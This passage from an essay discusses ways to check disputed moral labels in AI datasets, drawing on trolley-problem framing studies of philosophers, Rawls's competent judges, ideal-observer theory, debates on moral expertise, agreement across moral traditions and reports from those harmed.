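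In a small experiment, the reviewer could measure how much the facts matter by giving one random group of new annotators the original text and another group the same text with the surgical details. If 20% of the first group and 70% of the second choose "cruel", the details changed the verdict of about half the annotators. People on both sides of the question should help choose and write the added details, because readers are more likely to choose "cruel" if the text mentions the bones but not the shelter.

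Annotators may already agree on the facts of the doctor's lie: the woman had three weeks to live, she believed the doctor, the answer calmed her, and she would have spent the time the same way had she known the truth. They can still disagree about whether honesty matters when it brings only distress, and medical records can't resolve that disagreement.

The reviewer should check that the annotators agree on the facts, since one may be assuming that the woman had an estranged brother she would have wanted to see. It helps to ask each annotator which fact, if false, would change their label. The reviewer can look up any fact they name, but if nobody can name one, facts alone will not confirm or refute the flag.

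### The same case in other words

A label should stay the same if only the wording of the case or the order in which annotators see the cases changes. To test wording, a reviewer writes a second version of the case with the same facts and gives each version to a different random group. One version might say that the doctor "lied to comfort her" and the other that he "comforted her with something he knew was untrue". The new version must not add information. Replacing "declawed" with "had the last bone of every toe amputated" would be a factual check, because many readers would learn something from it.

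If the two groups give different answers and the case has one true label, some of the answers must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which ones.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have run tests like this on professional philosophers, using variants of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing is worse.

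In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of cases, including Push and Switch, in varying order. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

The participants then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death as a means to a good end is worse than causing one as a side effect. The doctrine is often used to explain why pushing is worse. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of two pairs of cases pointed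 the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit verdicts that depended on question order.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with 497 people with a graduate degree in philosophy and 921 with one in another subject. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, a case in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

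Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. The safe programme saves 200 of them, while the risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half of the participants read how many people each programme would save, and the other half read how many would die.

| Answer | Who answered | One version | Other version |
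|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally good or bad | Everyone | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Drop and Switch are equally good or bad | Everyone | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| The two boxcar cases are equally good or bad | Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| The two boxcar cases are equally good or bad | Other philosophers | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
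| The risky programme is better | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| The risky programme is better | Other academics | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The order seems to have affected the ethics specialists most, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison, and the difference from other philosophers could be due to chance. The 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were affected no less than the rest. The earlier effect of order on acceptance of the doctrine of double effect did not recur. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second.

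If one of the two programmes really is better, many of the philosophers' answers were wrong. If the risky one is better, 68% were wrong in the "saved" version and 21% in the "die" version, or about 45% on average. If the safe one is better, the average is about 55%. But a one-in-four chance of saving 800 people saves 200 on average, the same as the safe programme. Someone who thinks the two are equally good still has to pick one, and may choose based on the wording. In that case neither answer is an error, but a label based on that choice is arbitrary.

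The answers could also differ for other reasons that don't involve a mistake. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe programme look better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster each person judged, but those answers were closer to an even split. People can also learn from the order of the cases. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may see for the first time what is wrong with diverting the boxcar. This is less likely for philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years.

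The order in which people saw the cases affected some verdicts more than others. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for pushing was 5.5 when people saw it first and 5.2 when they saw it second. The average for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when seen first and 4.2 when seen second, which moved it from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. A project that turned these ratings into labels could trust "bad" for pushing much more than either label for diverting the boxcar.

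A project can also limit the effect of case order by giving each annotator a different random order. This makes the error closer to random, so pooling the labels can reduce it. If every annotator sees the cases in the same order, the error is systematic and a model will learn it.

### More time, more information and no stake in the answer

If annotators chose a label in haste or ignorance, a reviewer can ask for a new judgement under better conditions. John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, described what those conditions might be. His competent judges are people of at least normal intelligence who know how the world works, look for reasons on both sides, watch for their own prejudices and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls deliberately did not define competence by the verdicts people give, because the verdicts of people chosen for giving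 the right answers could not serve as evidence of what is right.

Rawls counts even a competent judge's verdict only if it meets certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have inquired carefully into the facts, and must have heard from everyone concerned. The judge must also feel certain, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases in the same way. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to use these verdicts to test principles. Similarly, an annotator who labels the declawing by looking up "cruelty" in the guidelines may apply the definition correctly, but the label is no evidence that the definition is right.

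Rawls excluded hypothetical cases and preferred ordinary ones that are not too difficult. By this standard the trolley experiments do not show how reliable competent judges are, because nobody in them faced a real conflict of interests, but the standard would also exclude most of the scenarios in moral datasets. Rawls also required that the judges agree, which removes more cases. If a third of the competent judges thought that the doctor should have told the truth, a third thought that he was right to lie and a third could not say, none of their verdicts would count, and the method would provide no replacement for the flagged label.

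In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth argued that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This imaginary person knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience involved, is impartial, calm and consistent, and is otherwise normal. A real person could meet Rawls's standard for a judge, but nobody could meet Firth's for an observer, so critics have asked how anyone could find out what such an observer would think.

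Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that people only have to predict an ideal observer's reactions, much as a zoologist can predict how a bat will react without navigating by echo. As people learn more about a case and become aware of their biases, their verdicts should come closer to the observer's. Kawall recommends, for example, talking to others, who may notice prejudices that a person cannot see in themselves. People can also learn from moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who founded a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression.

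Kawall replies to the objection that nobody can be sure of having predicted correctly by saying that knowledge doesn't require certainty, only predictions that are in fact reliable. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that moral knowledge is possible, but it is less help to a reviewer who wants to know whether a particular label is wrong. Nobody can compare a moral prediction with what the ideal observer thinks in the way that a zoologist can compare a prediction about a bat with what the bat does.

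Some conditions are easy to arrange. The reviewer can pay annotators the same whatever they answer, hide which label is the original and which is the model's suggestion, and exclude anyone with a personal interest in the case. Annotators can read statements from both sides and return to the case the next day. However, impartiality and first-hand knowledge can conflict. For example, a vet who performs declawing knows more about it than almost anyone, but also earns money from it.

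It is uncertain whether extra time helps. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine the case described differently, then made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others over the boxcar cases, with a median of 98 seconds for the first case instead of 49, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Reflection did change some answers, with 39% of these participants rating the two acts as equal, compared with 54% of the others. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

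A minute and a half is still very short compared with the hour a hospital ethics committee might spend discussing the doctor's lie after reading the patient's records. The experiment provides little evidence about whether that kind of deliberation would help, but it does suggest that a project can't expect much from telling crowd workers to slow down.

### Ethicists as the reference standard

A project that doubts a moral label might ask an ethicist to check it. Peter Singer (2024) recalls that he wrote his article "Moral Experts" (1972) to oppose the philosopher C. D. Broad's view that telling people what they ought to do is no part of a moral philosopher's job. In a passage reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, Singer argues that answering moral questions takes work. One has to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a moral position and guard against bias,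 which in his own case might come from wanting to eat meat. He concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who has neither.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it. They widely accept that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, and a smaller majority think philosophers are also better at judging them. The survey is evidence of what philosophers believe about their own profession, and they have a stake in the answer.

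The experiments on order and wording count against using ethicists' verdicts as a reference standard. Singer could reply that the participants had neither ample time nor any information to gather, so the experiments did not test the main advantages he described. Still, the participants' familiarity with the concepts and arguments did not protect them from irrelevant influences.

Later results are a little more favourable. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five scenarios, each with two versions. In one scenario, a man can make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Participants said whether he should do so, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other.

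Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Analyzed separately, the shark case showed a clear effect only in laypeople, and even that effect would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The philosophers were clearly influenced in one scenario, a version of the choice between a safe and a risky way to save lives. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell without testing where philosophers will do better.

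One earlier finding against philosophers' judgment now looks doubtful. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether the case was about themselves or someone else. Non-philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much, but in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group.

Even if some ethicists are better judges than most people, a project still has to identify them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on a moral theory. For instance, someone who thinks that only consequences matter might want a reviewer who is good at predicting how patients react to bad news, a skill that would matter little to someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself. The choice of expert would then largely decide the label. If McGrath is right that nobody can identify the better judges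 independently, an ethicist's verdict carries no more weight than anyone else's.

Ethicists' reasons may be more useful than their verdicts. One ethicist might point out that the annotators were judging two different things, since a doctor can be kind and still do something wrong. Another might notice that the doctor could have avoided the lie by saying that he hoped she would be there. Any annotator can decide whether such a point matters without taking the ethicist's word for it.

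### Agreement between moral traditions

If people from very different moral traditions reach the same verdict, local custom is unlikely to be the cause. How strong this evidence is depends on how the traditions are related. If three traditions each give the wrong verdict in 20% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.5% of the time. If two of them always agree because they took their verdicts from the same older teaching, that figure rises to 5.9%.

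Agreement between Judaism, Christianity and Islam is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they share scriptures and centuries of history. Annotators from different countries may likewise be less independent than they appear if they grew up with the same films and websites. Reviewers should collect verdicts separately, before the annotators can influence one another, and ask for reasons. If annotators give different reasons for the same verdict, that is some evidence that they reached it in different ways, though people can also invent reasons afterwards, as some of the philosophers in the trolley experiments seem to have done.

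A common cause weakens the evidence from agreement only if it would have produced the same verdict even if the verdict were mistaken. Nearly every society has rules against lying, probably because people everywhere have found that they cannot rely on liars. This experience explains the agreement and is also a good reason to have the rule. Similarly, several botanists may identify a plant correctly because they have all looked at the same leaves.

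Annotators from different cultures can still share a bias, and declawing cats is a clear example. Even if annotators from ten cultures all label it "not cruel", they are all humans, who benefit from declawing because it protects their furniture, and cats can't contribute labels. A label that goes against the annotators' own interests is better evidence, such as when cat owners with ruined furniture call declawing cruel. They might still be wrong, for example because they are sentimental about their pets, but convenience can't explain their answer.

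Moral traditions may not agree about the doctor's lie. Kant condemned even well-meant lies, while a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, could approve of this one if it did nothing but good. Both traditions disapprove of most lies, but that doesn't help because the annotators already agreed about that. Where traditions conflict, the check cannot confirm either label. If a project counts traditions instead, the result will depend on how it divides them.

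Little direct evidence exists on how often independent traditions agree about the kinds of cases in datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues compared Indian workers' verdicts with the original labels only on scenarios that had already passed a filter for agreement, so a comparison on unfiltered cases would be more informative.

### The people and animals affected

Annotators often have to guess how much an act hurts someone, and the person affected usually knows better. A reviewer can ask people who stammer how jokes about stammering affect them, or ask people who receive a certain kind of message whether they changed their behaviour afterwards. Their answers draw on experience the annotators may lack. Rawls similarly required a competent judge to find out what an interest means to the people who have it, and not to measure its worth by his own preferences.

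A vet can record whether declawed cats limp, eat less or bite more often than cats that still have their claws. Owners may be more likely to declaw cats that were already aggressive, so the vet should compare each cat's behaviour before and after the operation, or match each declawed cat with one of similar temperament that still has its claws. If declawed cats were in pain for months, that would refute an annotator who had labelled the operation "not cruel" because the cat would soon forget it.

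Evidence of suffering doesn't settle whether the suffering was justified. A vet who amputates a cat's toe to remove a tumour may cause as much pain as one who does it to stop the cat scratching a sofa, but only the second act might be cruel. People can also suffer without being wronged. An honest review may ruin the owner of a dirty restaurant, and a survey of the people affected would accurately record the owner's distress. Such reports may come close to settling whether the label "harmful" is correct, but a reviewer checking a label such as "cruel" or "wrong" also has to judge whether the act was justified.

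Reports of harm also contain errors. People insulted for years may hardly notice it any more, and someone in a legal dispute may exaggerate. A project that hears only from people who complained will overestimate the harm, and one that asks only current employees about a bullying manager will miss those who left.

The case of the woman who believed her doctor is harder, because she did not know there was anything to report. Asking her would have revealed the lie, and it is now too late to ask. The reviewer could ask other seriously ill patients whether they would want the truth in her position. If 80% said yes, the doctor probably acted against what she would have wanted, although she might have been one of the other 20%. An annotator who had assumed that dying patients prefer comfort would have to reconsider the label. But the survey would give no reason to change it to an annotator who thinks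 doctors may sometimes overrule such a wish out of kindness, because that annotator has made no mistake about what patients want.

### Counterparts for images and diagnoses

Each of these checks resembles one that people have used on images or medical data, but the moral version usually confirms less. Tracing the snake photograph to Utah was enough to change its label because nobody disputed what a sidewinder is. Learning what declawing involves settles whether it is cruel only for people who already agree on what counts as cruel.

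| Check on a moral label | Nearest counterpart | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the facts | Tracing a snake photograph to where the photographer lived | The annotators relied on a false belief | Whether the true facts make the act wrong |
| Changing the wording or order | Asking a doctor to grade the same retina photograph twice | The label depends on something irrelevant | Which of the two answers is right |
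| Better conditions for judging | Re-annotating ImageNet with trained annotators and more time | The annotators would not repeat the label after careful thought | Mistakes that survive careful thought |
| Asking ethicists | Asking retina specialists to discuss a disputed grade | The annotators missed a distinction or a bad argument | Whether the ethicists' own verdict is better |
| Comparing moral traditions | Comparing models trained on different data | Local custom did not produce the verdict | Causes of error common to all the traditions |
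| Asking or observing those affected | Following up patients after a clear mammogram | The act did harm that the annotators overlooked | Whether the harm was justified |
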